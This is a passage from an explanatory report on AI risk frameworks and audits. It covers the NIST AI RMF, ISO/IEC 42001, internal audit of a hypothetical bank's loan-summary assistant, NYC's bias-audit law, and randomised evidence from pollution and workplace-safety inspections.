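The same records support claim 1 in the bank's assurance case, so the bank only has to produce them once. But Measure 2.5 contains no pass mark. A bank with serious errors in 5% of its summaries could document those errors just as carefully and argue that its system was valid enough. Anyone who reads that the bank has "completed" this item still has to ask what result it got and what limit it set.

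### Profiles and the revision of version 1.0

A *profile* applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST released its generative AI profile in July 2024, with 12 groups of risks and suggested actions for each. Several apply to the loan assistant, including invented content, officers' over-reliance on the output, attacks through uploaded documents and weaknesses in bought components. The profile uses *confabulation* to mean false content that a model states confidently. This term fits an invented income better than an omitted debt, so a bank that built its tests only from the profile's headings could miss omitted debts, one of its most serious risks.

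NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and a note now posted with it online gives part of the reason. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The revision was still in progress as of mid-2026.

It is unclear how much the changes will affect the framework's material on harmful bias. The law prohibits the bank from discriminating in lending, so the bank should keep its disparity test whatever the new version contains. It should also record which version it used, since "the NIST framework" could soon refer to two different texts.

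On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The finished profile is meant to guide operators who use AI towards specific risk management practices. The US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure, so banks may be among the readers, though a profile aimed at keeping payments running might be of little use for loan summaries. A concept note is only a plan for a document, so a company cannot sensibly claim to follow it.

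### What "aligned with NIST" can mean

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, but the NIST framework has no internationally accepted certification, which Sigman lists as a main difference between the two. A claim of alignment with the NIST framework is therefore usually the organisation's own, and the amount of work behind it can vary widely.

A claim to follow the NIST framework may mean only that someone has read it and used its four functions as headings in a policy. A stronger claim might mean that staff have matched each of the 72 outcomes to an existing procedure. This can reveal gaps in the procedures, but it still provides no evidence about a particular system. The most useful claim is dated, covers one named system, and gives the evidence and gaps for each outcome. NIST suggests comparing a *current profile* of what the organisation does now with a *target profile*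 of what it wants to achieve. The difference becomes a list of work to do.

A useful claim about the loan assistant, with invented figures, might read: "On 1 March 2027, the model risk team assessed loan assistant version 4.1 against AI RMF 1.0 and the generative AI profile. It found adequate evidence for 61 of the 72 outcomes and listed the other 11, including fairness, for action before launch." This is more informative than "our AI is fully aligned with NIST", even though it reports a failure, because a reader can ask to see the 61 pieces of evidence and the plan for the other 11.

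The count of 61 should not be treated as a score, because the missing outcomes could be minor gaps in paperwork or could include a disparity that makes the system unfit to use. An internal auditor or outside firm could check the assessment, and the bank should then say who checked it and what they examined.

NIST also publishes *crosswalks*, tables that match parts of its framework with parts of other standards. A bank with ISO/IEC 42001 procedures can use one to find evidence it already has for the NIST framework. A match shows that the two documents cover the same subject, but they may require different amounts of work on it.

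### When a state law refers to a framework

Some US states have given voluntary frameworks a legal role. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation through its own testing or review. The company also had to show that it otherwise complied with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. Texas's AI law, as passed in 2025, offered a defence to a company that discovered a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

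Legislatures can amend, delay or repeal such provisions, so a bank needs to check the text in force before relying on either one. Both laws, as passed, referred to the most recent version of the NIST document, so a company that followed version 1.0 could have to update its evidence when NIST issues the revision.

A defence of this kind makes vague claims of alignment risky. If a state accused the bank of unlawful discrimination through the loan assistant, a page on its website about responsible AI would help little. The bank would need records made at the time, showing what it assessed, found and corrected. A certificate could support part of its defence, but only if the certificate's scope included the assistant. Sigman, whose firm sells certification, cautions that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not guarantee compliance with any state or foreign law.

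### What a process standard can and cannot establish

One argument for process standards is that a test report covers only one version of a system on one date. When the vendor replaces the model, applicants depend on someone noticing, repeating the tests and having the authority to delay the launch. ISO/IEC 42001 requires processes for this work, and the surveillance audits let outsiders check that staff still carry them out. A bank with 40 AI systems also benefits from using one method for all of them instead of letting each department invent its own.

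An organization can follow a good process and still get bad results. Two banks could hold identical-looking ISO/IEC 42001 certificates even if 0.4% of loan summaries contain serious errors at one and 5% do at the other. Both could have measured the rate, recorded it, set a limit above it and had a senior manager accept the risk. An auditor might challenge the second bank's reasoning, but the standard sets no maximum error rate.

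The standard does require an organisation to assess harm to people, test its systems and correct its failures, so a bank that ignored complaints about omitted debts would not meet it. This is a convincing defence of the standard where neglect leaves a trace in the records, but a weaker one where a limit was too generous from the start. Haddon-Cave criticised audits of military safety cases for tending to examine process rather than substance, and the same criticism applies here.

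The two sides disagree less when the claim is specific. In the loan assistant's assurance case, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the right scope would be reasonable supporting evidence for claim 5, that no new version goes live without retesting. It would provide almost no support for claim 1, on serious errors, or claim 3, on disparities between ethnic groups. Whether certification improves results across many organisations is a separate question that needs evidence about outcomes.

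An auditor can often learn more from a missing process than from an existing one. If the bank cannot show how it controls prompt changes, the auditor has good reason to doubt that the February test results apply to the system officers are using in July. Even if the bank can show this, the auditor still has to read the test results.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286:2026 | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
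| Main subject | How an organisation manages AI | How a provider meets its quality management duties under EU law | How an organisation manages AI risks |
| Who can use it | Developers, providers and users of AI | Providers of AI systems | Any organisation |
| How it defines coverage | A declared scope, with a statement of applicability | A set of AI systems and the boundaries of the quality system, in the 2025 draft | The organisation decides; a profile can make this explicit |
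| Who checks | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate | The provider first; authorities can examine its compliance | Usually only the organisation itself |
| Legal effect | None in itself, though a law can refer to it | Presumption of compliance with the duties it covers | Voluntary, though a law can refer to it |
| Status | In force since December 2023; rules for certifiers since July 2025 | Cited with effect from 14 October 2026 | Version 1.0 under revision; generative AI profile available; infrastructure profile at concept stage |
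| What citing it shows about the loan assistant | The bank has processes for managing it, if it is in scope | The bank has a quality system designed for its legal duties, if it follows the standard | Very little without a dated assessment of the assistant |
| What the reader still needs | Scope, statement of applicability and test results | Technical file and evidence for accuracy, oversight and other duties | Version used, evidence for each outcome, gaps and test results |

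## What does internal audit examine, and what does it ask to see?

Within the bank, internal auditors are the most likely to read the test results closely after launch. They leave validation to the model risk team and judge whether the bank's controls are well designed and whether staff carry them out. These controls include the panel of bureau debts and the rule that no new prompt goes live before a retest. Auditors may still rerun part of a test to check whether the bank can trust its own reports.

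### The Institute's framework

In 2017, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published one of the first frameworks for auditing AI. Its current *AI Auditing Framework* has sections on governance, management and internal audit, which follow the three lines. The IIA (2024) describes it as a guide to finding AI risks and the controls over them, with a checklist for a first assessment that auditors should adapt to their organisation. It is meant to provide only *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence.

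The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* are four questionnaires for members, which IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) described in August as a recent addition. Auditors use one to assess the board's oversight of AI and another to learn how management handles AI risks. The bank's risk managers use a third to assess management's work, and the board's audit committee uses the fourth to check whether internal audit's own plan covers AI adequately. Questionnaires are a quick way to learn who is responsible for what, but the answers are only claims. If the head of lending writes that officers review every summary, the auditor still has to look at what the officers do.

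The framework is not mandatory. The IIA's binding rules are its general standards and its *Topical Requirements*, which set a minimum for audits of particular subjects. Auditors must follow a Topical Requirement when their risk assessment leads them to audit its subject. According to The IIA's *What are Topical Requirements?*, they must then keep evidence that they considered each item and record why they left any out.

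The IIA appears to have no Topical Requirement for AI as of early December 2026. Writing on its behalf, Seeuws and Stroebel Powers (2025) explain in *Topical Requirements Raise the Standard* that people do not yet agree on how to govern and control AI, so guidance suits it better than a requirement for now. That disagreement is a good reason not to prescribe detailed tests, but a weaker reason to set no minimum at all, since most of the frameworks described earlier call for basics such as an inventory and a named approver.

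An audit of the loan assistant could still fall under other requirements. The cybersecurity requirement took effect in February 2026, according to Duarte, Durrant and Wright in *Embedding the IIA Topical Requirement on cyber security*. Another covers third parties such as the vendor. The auditors might therefore have to examine the vendor contract and the protection against hidden instructions, but these rules do not specifically require them to ask how often the summary omits a debt.

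### Following one release

In this invented example, the bank has fixed the disparity that blocked its launch in March 2027. Its software now removes names from documents before the model reads them. The bank wrote prompt version 13 for this change, repeated its tests in April and launched on 10 May. In August, an internal auditor picks that release and follows it through the records.

1. *Inventory.* Row 31 gives the owner, the vendor, model version 4.1 and prompt version 13. The auditor compares the row with the vendor's invoices and the live system's settings.
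2. *Risk entry.* Earlier versions of the entry for omitted debts show that the committee set its limit of 10 unaffordable loans a year on 11 January, before the first test.
3. *Test result.* The entry links to the April test, in which the summary omitted a debt in 11 of 5,000 applications. The auditor recounts the omissions from the saved outputs.
4. *Model version.* The test report contains the hash of prompt version 13. The auditor calculates the hash of the prompt in the May release, and the two match. For the model, there is only the vendor's version name to compare.
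5. *Approval.* The minutes show that the credit risk committee approved the release on 4 May and kept its condition that the lending department repeat the officer trial by 1 June. The department ran the trial on 27 May, and officers caught 168 of 200 planted omissions. The estimate is now about 7 unaffordable loans a year, still under the limit.
6. *Override log.* From launch to the end of July, officers decided about 22,700 applications and departed from the recommendation in about 200, or 0.9%. In trial running before launch, when officers could not see the recommendation, their decisions differed from it in 6% of cases.

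The auditor cannot tell from the override figures alone whether officers were right to change their minds when they saw a good recommendation or had stopped checking. To investigate, the auditor could take 100 cases in which the officer followed the recommendation and look at which documents the officer opened and for how long. A senior officer could then decide the same cases without seeing the recommendation.

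An auditor who starts from an approved release cannot find an unapproved one, so the auditor must also work backwards from live decisions. The auditor draws 40 applications at random from the logs, notes the prompt version used for each and looks for its approval. Several of the July applications used prompt version 14. Listing every prompt version in the logs is safer, because a random sample of 40 would have only about a 38% chance of including a version that was live for one of the 83 days.

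### Rerunning a sample of tests

The auditor can rerun the whole test for omitted debts because software does the checking. The count may differ slightly, since the assistant's output varies between runs. A rerun that produced 14 omissions instead of 11 would be within ordinary variation, but if it produced 30, the bank would have to explain what had changed.

For the general accuracy test, which people have to grade, the auditor could ask an experienced officer from outside the project to regrade 60 summaries that the original reviewers had passed, without telling the officer that they had passed. At 20 minutes each, this takes 20 hours. The sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one summary with a serious error if 5% of the passed summaries had one, but only a 45% chance if 1% did. Finding no serious errors would therefore be good evidence that the reviewers were not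 careless, but it could not show that the error rate is below the bank's 1% limit.

Reruns are possible only while the vendor still offers version 4.1. If the vendor has withdrawn it, the auditor can only regrade saved outputs, so the bank has a strong reason to save them.

### Design failures, operating failures and missing evidence

A control has a *design failure* if it would not achieve its purpose even if staff followed it perfectly. It has an *operating failure* if the design is sound but staff do not follow it. *Missing evidence* means the auditor cannot tell whether the control worked. It makes sense to check the design first, because there is little point in sampling 100 uses of a control that cannot work.

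Auditors usually write a finding so that the reader learns what should have happened, what did happen, why, what the effect was and what management should do. The August audit might include these three:

- *Design failure, check of bank statements.* Officers must look for debts that appear only in bank statements, because the summary omitted 9% of them in the February test. The officer's screen shows only the latest month's statement. A debt that the applicant repays every three months would appear there about one time in three, so an officer who follows the procedure exactly will still miss most such debts. The lending department designed the check with monthly repayments in mind. By 31 October, it should make the check work for less frequent repayments and test the result.
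- *Operating failure, prompt version 14.* The release procedure requires a retest before any new prompt goes live. The lending department released this prompt on 6 July and tested it on 9 July, because the person covering for the usual release manager did not know the rule. The prompt passed, but the assistant had already used it on about 800 applications. The department should review those applications and make its software block any release that has no test report.
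- *Missing evidence, April disparity test.* The bank must be able to show that an applicant's apparent ethnicity does not affect the recommendation. A signed report records no significant difference in 1,000 matched pairs, but the bank did not keep the recommendations, and the vendor deleted its copies after 30 days, as the contract requires. Internal audit therefore cannot confirm the result. The model risk team should rerun the test by 30 September and keep the outputs.

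Mislabelling a problem leads to the wrong fix. For example, more training would not help officers see a payment that is not on their screen. The missing outputs do not show that the assistant discriminates, and the auditor should not imply that they do, but the bank can no longer rely on the report. It can replace the missing evidence by rerunning the test. If the logs had not recorded which documents officers opened in May, no later test could recover that information.

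The labels can also overlap. If staff skip the retest three times in a year, the auditor should ask whether the procedure is practical, because a control that busy people regularly ignore may also have a design failure.

### The records to request

Auditors normally send a list of the records they need before they start. For the loan assistant, it might look like this.

| Record | What it should prove | Common defect |
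|---|---|---|
| AI inventory and supplier invoices | The bank knows which AI systems it uses | A tool that one department bought is missing |
| Risk register, with earlier versions | The committee set its limit before seeing the results | New ratings have overwritten the old ones |
| Test plan, reports, outputs and log of all runs | The result is genuine and applies to this use | Only the successful run is on file |
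| Configuration record | The bank tested the system it now runs | The report names the model but not the prompt |
| Committee papers and minutes | People with authority accepted the risk after seeing the bad results | The minutes record a decision but no reasons |
| Release log | Every change passed its tests first | Urgent changes have no entry |
| Decision and override log | Officers make their own decisions | The log leaves out which documents they opened |
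| Officer trial results | Officers catch the assistant's errors | The file contains only training attendance |
| Vendor contract and change notices | The bank hears of new versions in time to test them | Notices stop at the purchasing department |
| Complaints and incidents | Reports of faults reach someone who can act | Staff record the complaint but not the assistant's part in it |

The auditor should extract the logs directly from the system where possible, because the department under audit could otherwise leave out awkward cases, even by accident. Comparing totals also helps. If the lending system shows 22,700 decisions and the override log holds 22,100, the auditor needs to account for the other 600 before sampling the log.

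### An early method, from 2020

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, describes the internal audit method best known among AI researchers. At the time, outsiders did much of the published auditing of AI, on products already released. Raji and colleagues proposed that a company's own auditors examine a system before launch, in five stages. The auditors define the scope, map the people and processes involved, collect documents such as model cards, test the system, and consider whether the results fit the company's principles and what it should do about the risks.

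In a bank, the model risk team would do much of this work, especially the testing, so "internal audit" has a broader meaning here than in the three lines model. The method is also limited by using the company's own principles as the standard, because a company with weak principles could pass easily. Raji and colleagues illustrated their proposal with hypothetical systems, so their examples cannot show that the method reduces harm.

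### A third-party method, from 2026

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed a more detailed method for third parties, whom they define as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. The bank's internal auditors would meet that definition, although ISO/IEC would class their work as first-party.

The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and those the system affects. A matrix shows how much responsibility each role has for each of seven stages, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring after launch. The assessor then interviews people about the stages that concern them and collects the data, code, models and documents.

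A *maturity matrix* turns this material into ratings. For each topic, the assessor rates both the process and its outcome as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. One topic is whether the system suits the organisation's existing work. A bank would be rated lagging on process if nobody had considered how officers assess loans today, and lagging on outcome if the existing method were better than the assistant in every relevant respect.

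The report ends with one of four grades for the whole system:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate it.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of basic industry expectations.
3. The system meets basic expectations, without evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and the most advanced industry standards.

The lowest grade is a good idea because it keeps an assessor from treating missing evidence as a pass or a fail. Weighting all topics equally is less suitable for an approval decision, where one serious fault, such as a disparity between ethnic groups, may be reason enough to stop.

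Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four employees about an abandoned tool for labelling business documents. They found that the firm had built it largely because leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and that developers had not properly consulted its intended users. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a system for allocating housing, which was still in testing. One user wanted to know how the model affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out.

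They also interviewed two experts from large financial companies, who considered the method comprehensive and easy to learn. The experts had heard a ten-minute presentation but had not used the method.

These observations are useful, but they prove very little about the method. The researchers applied their own tool and used the first pilot to help design the maturity matrix, so it was not an independent test. They interviewed nobody from the communities the systems affect. They also didn't compare the method with any other, and an experienced auditor might have found the same problems without it. Most importantly, the pilots did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they did not test the half of the method that covers outcomes. On that evidence, the lowest of the four grades seems the natural one for both systems.

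Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years, in which organisations acted on the recommendations and assessors returned to see whether the systems had improved. Until someone does such a study, the bank can use the interview questions and rate process and outcome separately, but it should not treat a grade as a measurement of risk.

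### Are auditors ready?

Evidence on auditors' readiness comes mostly from surveys by companies with a commercial interest. *Focus on the Future* (Chambers, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 213 people in internal audit in North America and Europe. Only 28% were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively, and 63% of organisations had not defined a risk appetite or governance framework for AI. If an organisation has not decided how much risk is acceptable, an auditor has little to measure a system against. The audit software vendor Optro, formerly AuditBoard, commissioned the survey, and the respondents were volunteers from its customer panel, so they may not be typical.

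Many internal audit teams seem to be auditing AI. Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77% of audit functions have AI assessments in their plans. An "assessment" could be anything from tracing a release to asking whether a policy exists.

The organisations under audit are more confident. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a survey by Schellman, which sells audits, of 525 people in the United States who work on evaluating, deploying, securing or governing AI. Of these, 74% believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today, while 27% described its governance as fully mature. The survey did not audit the organisations, and one could pass without being fully mature, so the results do not support the full headline's claim that only 27% "actually are" ready. More tellingly,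 only 57% had a formal AI governance policy. If every respondent answered both questions, at least 17% believed their organisation could pass without one.

Other figures are easy to mistake for measures of readiness to audit AI. *Most audit teams lack strategic adoption and application of AI* (Davison, 2026) cites a Gartner webinar poll of 743 audit professionals, in which 93% of audit leaders reported some use of AI in their own work, for tasks such as planning and drafting. Auditing a loan assistant takes a different skill. Optro's *New Survey from The IIA and AuditBoard Report Reveals Growing Awareness* (2026) reports that four in ten audit leaders feel prepared for fraud committed with AI, which is also a separate matter from auditing AI systems.

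Some internal audit functions are also short of money. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), an Optro-sponsored survey of 373 heads of internal audit, found that 30% considered their funding insufficient in 2025, up from 22% a year earlier. Budgets held up better in financial services, where 40% of audit functions had an increase and 9% a cut, than in health care, where 33% had a cut, though only 30 health care organisations answered.

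### Skills and independence

The accounting firm Weaver says in a guide to the Institute's framework that auditors need to understand how AI works but do not need to code. This is true for much of the August audit, since a careful auditor can notice without coding that a test report is dated three days after a release. But someone on the audit team still has to calculate hashes, analyse the logs and rerun the omission test. If that person came from the model risk team, that team would be checking its own work, so internal audit needs its own specialist or an outside one.

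Weaver's *AI Is Here* also sensibly recommends starting with a small audit of a low-risk system, but one of its examples is a hiring tool, which EU law generally treats as high-risk. A tool that formats internal meeting notes would be a better system to audit first.

Auditors can do more good if they are involved early. Kim and colleagues found that people had left both of their pilot projects, taking knowledge of early decisions with them, and that asking users questions earlier might have spared the firm a tool nobody had asked for. An auditor who saw the loan assistant's design before launch could point out that the override log did not record which documents officers opened, while that field was still easy to add.

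But an auditor who helps design a control may later be reluctant to find fault with it. The IIA's 2023 paper *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* advises auditors to take an active part in AI projects from the start but not to own or take responsibility for any of the implementation. The profession's standards presume that auditors lack objectivity if they audit an activity they were responsible for within the previous 12 months. This rule may not cover an auditor who only advised on a control, because advising on it is not the same as being responsible for it. The bank should therefore have a different auditor examine that control.

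Whether the work is labeled assurance or advice also matters, because Topical Requirements are mandatory for assurance and only recommended for advice. If internal audit advises on the loan assistant's design in January, the board should not count that as the audit. The adviser should also put the comments in writing and say what a control must achieve, leaving the lending department to decide how. For example, the adviser could write that the log must show whether the officer opened the bank statements. Another auditor can later test the log against that requirement, whoever designed it.

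## Do audits and certificates make AI systems safer?

Internal audits, outside audits and certificates take money and staff time, so banks and regulators need to know whether they reduce harm. That depends on whether firms carry out the required audits, whether the audits find real faults, and whether the people affected end up better off. Success on one does not guarantee the others. Every employer could publish its audit on time even if all the audits were worthless, and a good audit could find a serious fault that nobody repairs.

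### Do firms comply?

The best evidence on compliance comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes as the world's first law requiring bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023 (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*).

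About five months later, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for Wright and colleagues. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Hiring software is common, so these shares look very low.

But a missing report or notice does not necessarily mean that an employer has broken the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, a shop that ranks applicants by a software score alone needs an audit, but a shop that uses the same software and gives the score the same weight as an interview does not. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the tool is covered. An employer covered by the law can also send its notice by email or post, where an investigator would not see it.

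Other employers may be breaking the law because they have never heard of it, or because they had an audit and kept the results private. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from those acting lawfully, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*. The researchers could count the employers that had visibly complied, but could not estimate how many were breaking the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results. Fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a published disparity could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer more.

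In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

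The second comparison is about how carefully the department read the audits. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the figures cannot show how many employers ignore the law. The 17 breaches are only potential ones, and the department has not agreed to investigate them in full.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells these bias audits, report the department's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence when most test complaints were misrouted. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches without them. The Comptroller considered that the law allows the department to look for breaches proactively, whereas Wright and colleagues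 had read it as giving the department no power to do so.

### Do the audits find faults?

Local Law 144 requires a narrow calculation. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor divides the share selected from each group by the highest share for any group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the *impact ratio* for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, although this is only a rule of thumb. The city's law sets no minimum. The law also largely leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024).

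For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 such audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so the audits do reveal disparities. Some of these will be due to chance. If a tool selects from two groups of 100 at the same true rate of 50%, one group's ratio will still fall below 0.8 about one time in ten, and most audits compare many groups.

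The audits can also miss disparities. The law allows an auditor to use invented test data when there are too few real applications, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 no matter how the tool scores real applicants. The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or no data from its own applicants.

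Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and rejects another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. Based on the known data, the selection rate for women is 0.9 times the rate for men. If all 50 of the other applicants were women, the true rate for women would be 45 in 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.6.

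Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants. Under the most extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. The true figure is unknown, but an auditor who reports only the 0.9 hides a large uncertainty.

The evidence on other methods is also thin. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 published tools for responsible AI, including checklists, documentation templates and software for measuring bias. Only 82, or 36%, came with any evidence that the tool was usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study or a test of the tool's code counted as evidence. The 82 include model cards and AMLAS, the York method for assurance cases, but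 this does not mean that anyone has shown that either prevents failures.

A tool without published evidence may still work, and some untested tools came from experts who had consulted widely. Kuehnert and colleagues worry that people will use such tools badly and gain "a false sense of assurance". Addressing that worry directly would require researchers to follow audited systems for some years and check whether those with good audit results failed less often, which none of these studies did.

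### Ratings and certificates that failed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued complex debt securities paid agencies to rate them, and many of the ratings proved unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) cites an International Monetary Fund finding on collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. Of those that Standard & Poor's rated AAA, its top grade, in 2005–2007, 80% had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009.

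Part of the error in the ratings was avoidable. The working paper cites research on one agency, whose internal surveillance team made more accurate judgements than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. But a rating is a forecast, and an honest forecaster could also have missed the collapse in house prices.

A second case is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 certification because the certificate covered a quality system. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material it had declared. The fraud went on for years before French authorities withdrew the implants in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine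 business records, though they had to act on signs of a problem. A bank could mislead auditors in much the same way by sending them the logs of its best-behaved AI system.

These cases show that serious failures happen, but not how often. Journalists and courts rarely examine certificates that turned out to be sound.

### What is known about outcomes for AI

Little direct evidence exists on whether audits or certificates reduce the harm that AI systems cause. Wright and colleagues conclude that the design of Local Law 144 prevents researchers from knowing whether the law reduces or increases discrimination in hiring. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. That study may help, but it will not necessarily isolate the effect of auditing the tools. Kim and colleagues ran two pilots that did not measure outcomes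 either, and they observe that audits are meant to hold organisations accountable but rarely do.

Comparing certified firms with others would not show whether certification makes AI systems safer. Careful firms are probably more likely to seek a certificate, so their systems might make fewer errors even if certification had no effect. A fair test needs some element of chance in which firms are audited or what kind of audit they get. Researchers have run such tests in other fields.

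### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. Auditors visit three times, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. In the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in the published version of the same paper, describe a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of the factories under new rules:

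- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement probably did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

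Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The average effect was modest, but the reductions came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest threat from the regulator.

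Low prices help explain the false reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the 2012 version of the paper estimates that a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported. Inventing readings was risky over repeated visits. An auditor who did so on ten visits, each with an independent 20% chance of a check, would have about an 89% chance of being checked at least once.

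The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they could not measure experimentally how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to issue guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Workplace safety inspections

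*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces chosen at random for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that had no inspection. Injury rates fell by 9.4% after an inspection (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

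The study is less conclusive than its title suggests because the researchers did not know exactly which workplaces had been in the random draw and had to choose a comparison group by matching industry, region and size. The Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate in its review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

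The same team then studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

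Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate a larger effect for the federal programme, with each inspection reducing serious injuries by 9% over five years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 3% is an average over all the selected workplaces, including the fifth that inspectors never visited, and does not adjust for the 24% of comparison workplaces that were inspected within the next three years. The safest reading is that inspections probably reduce injuries by between a few percent and a tenth.

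Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. A bank with 40 AI systems could likewise start by auditing those likely to do the most harm, though it would need reliable records of past harm to identify them.

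### How far the results carry over to AI

| | Gujarat, under the new rules | US workplace inspections | A typical AI audit or certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Chance | A public agency sends its own inspectors | The firm |
| What the auditor checks | Pollution against a legal limit | Hazards against safety rules | Processes, or measures with no set pass mark |
| Whether anyone repeats the tests | Yes, at random | Not part of the study | Rarely |
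| What a bad result can bring | A fine or closure | A fine and an order to fix the hazard | Loss of a certificate, or nothing |
| How researchers measured harm | An independent survey | Injury records | Often no such record exists |

The finding about auditors' incentives applies best to AI certification. Under Gujarat's original system, the regulator certified audit teams, limited how many factories each could take, barred an audit firm from keeping one client for more than three years in a row, and could ban those who cheated. Auditors still falsified readings on a large scale. ISO/IEC 42006 sets similar kinds of rules for AI certifiers and also leaves the client to choose and pay them. The Gujarat result suggests that rules about competence and conduct are not enough when the client can switch auditors and nobody repeats the tests. It does not show that AI certifiers lie, since they may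 have more to lose.

A bank could adopt much of the reform without waiting for a regulator. For the loan assistant, the model risk team could pick an outside testing firm at random from an approved list and pay it a flat fee from a budget the lending department does not control. A second firm could regrade a random fifth of the summaries. This would be weaker than the Gujarat system because the bank would still pay both firms, but the department that wants the assistant could no longer choose a lenient tester.

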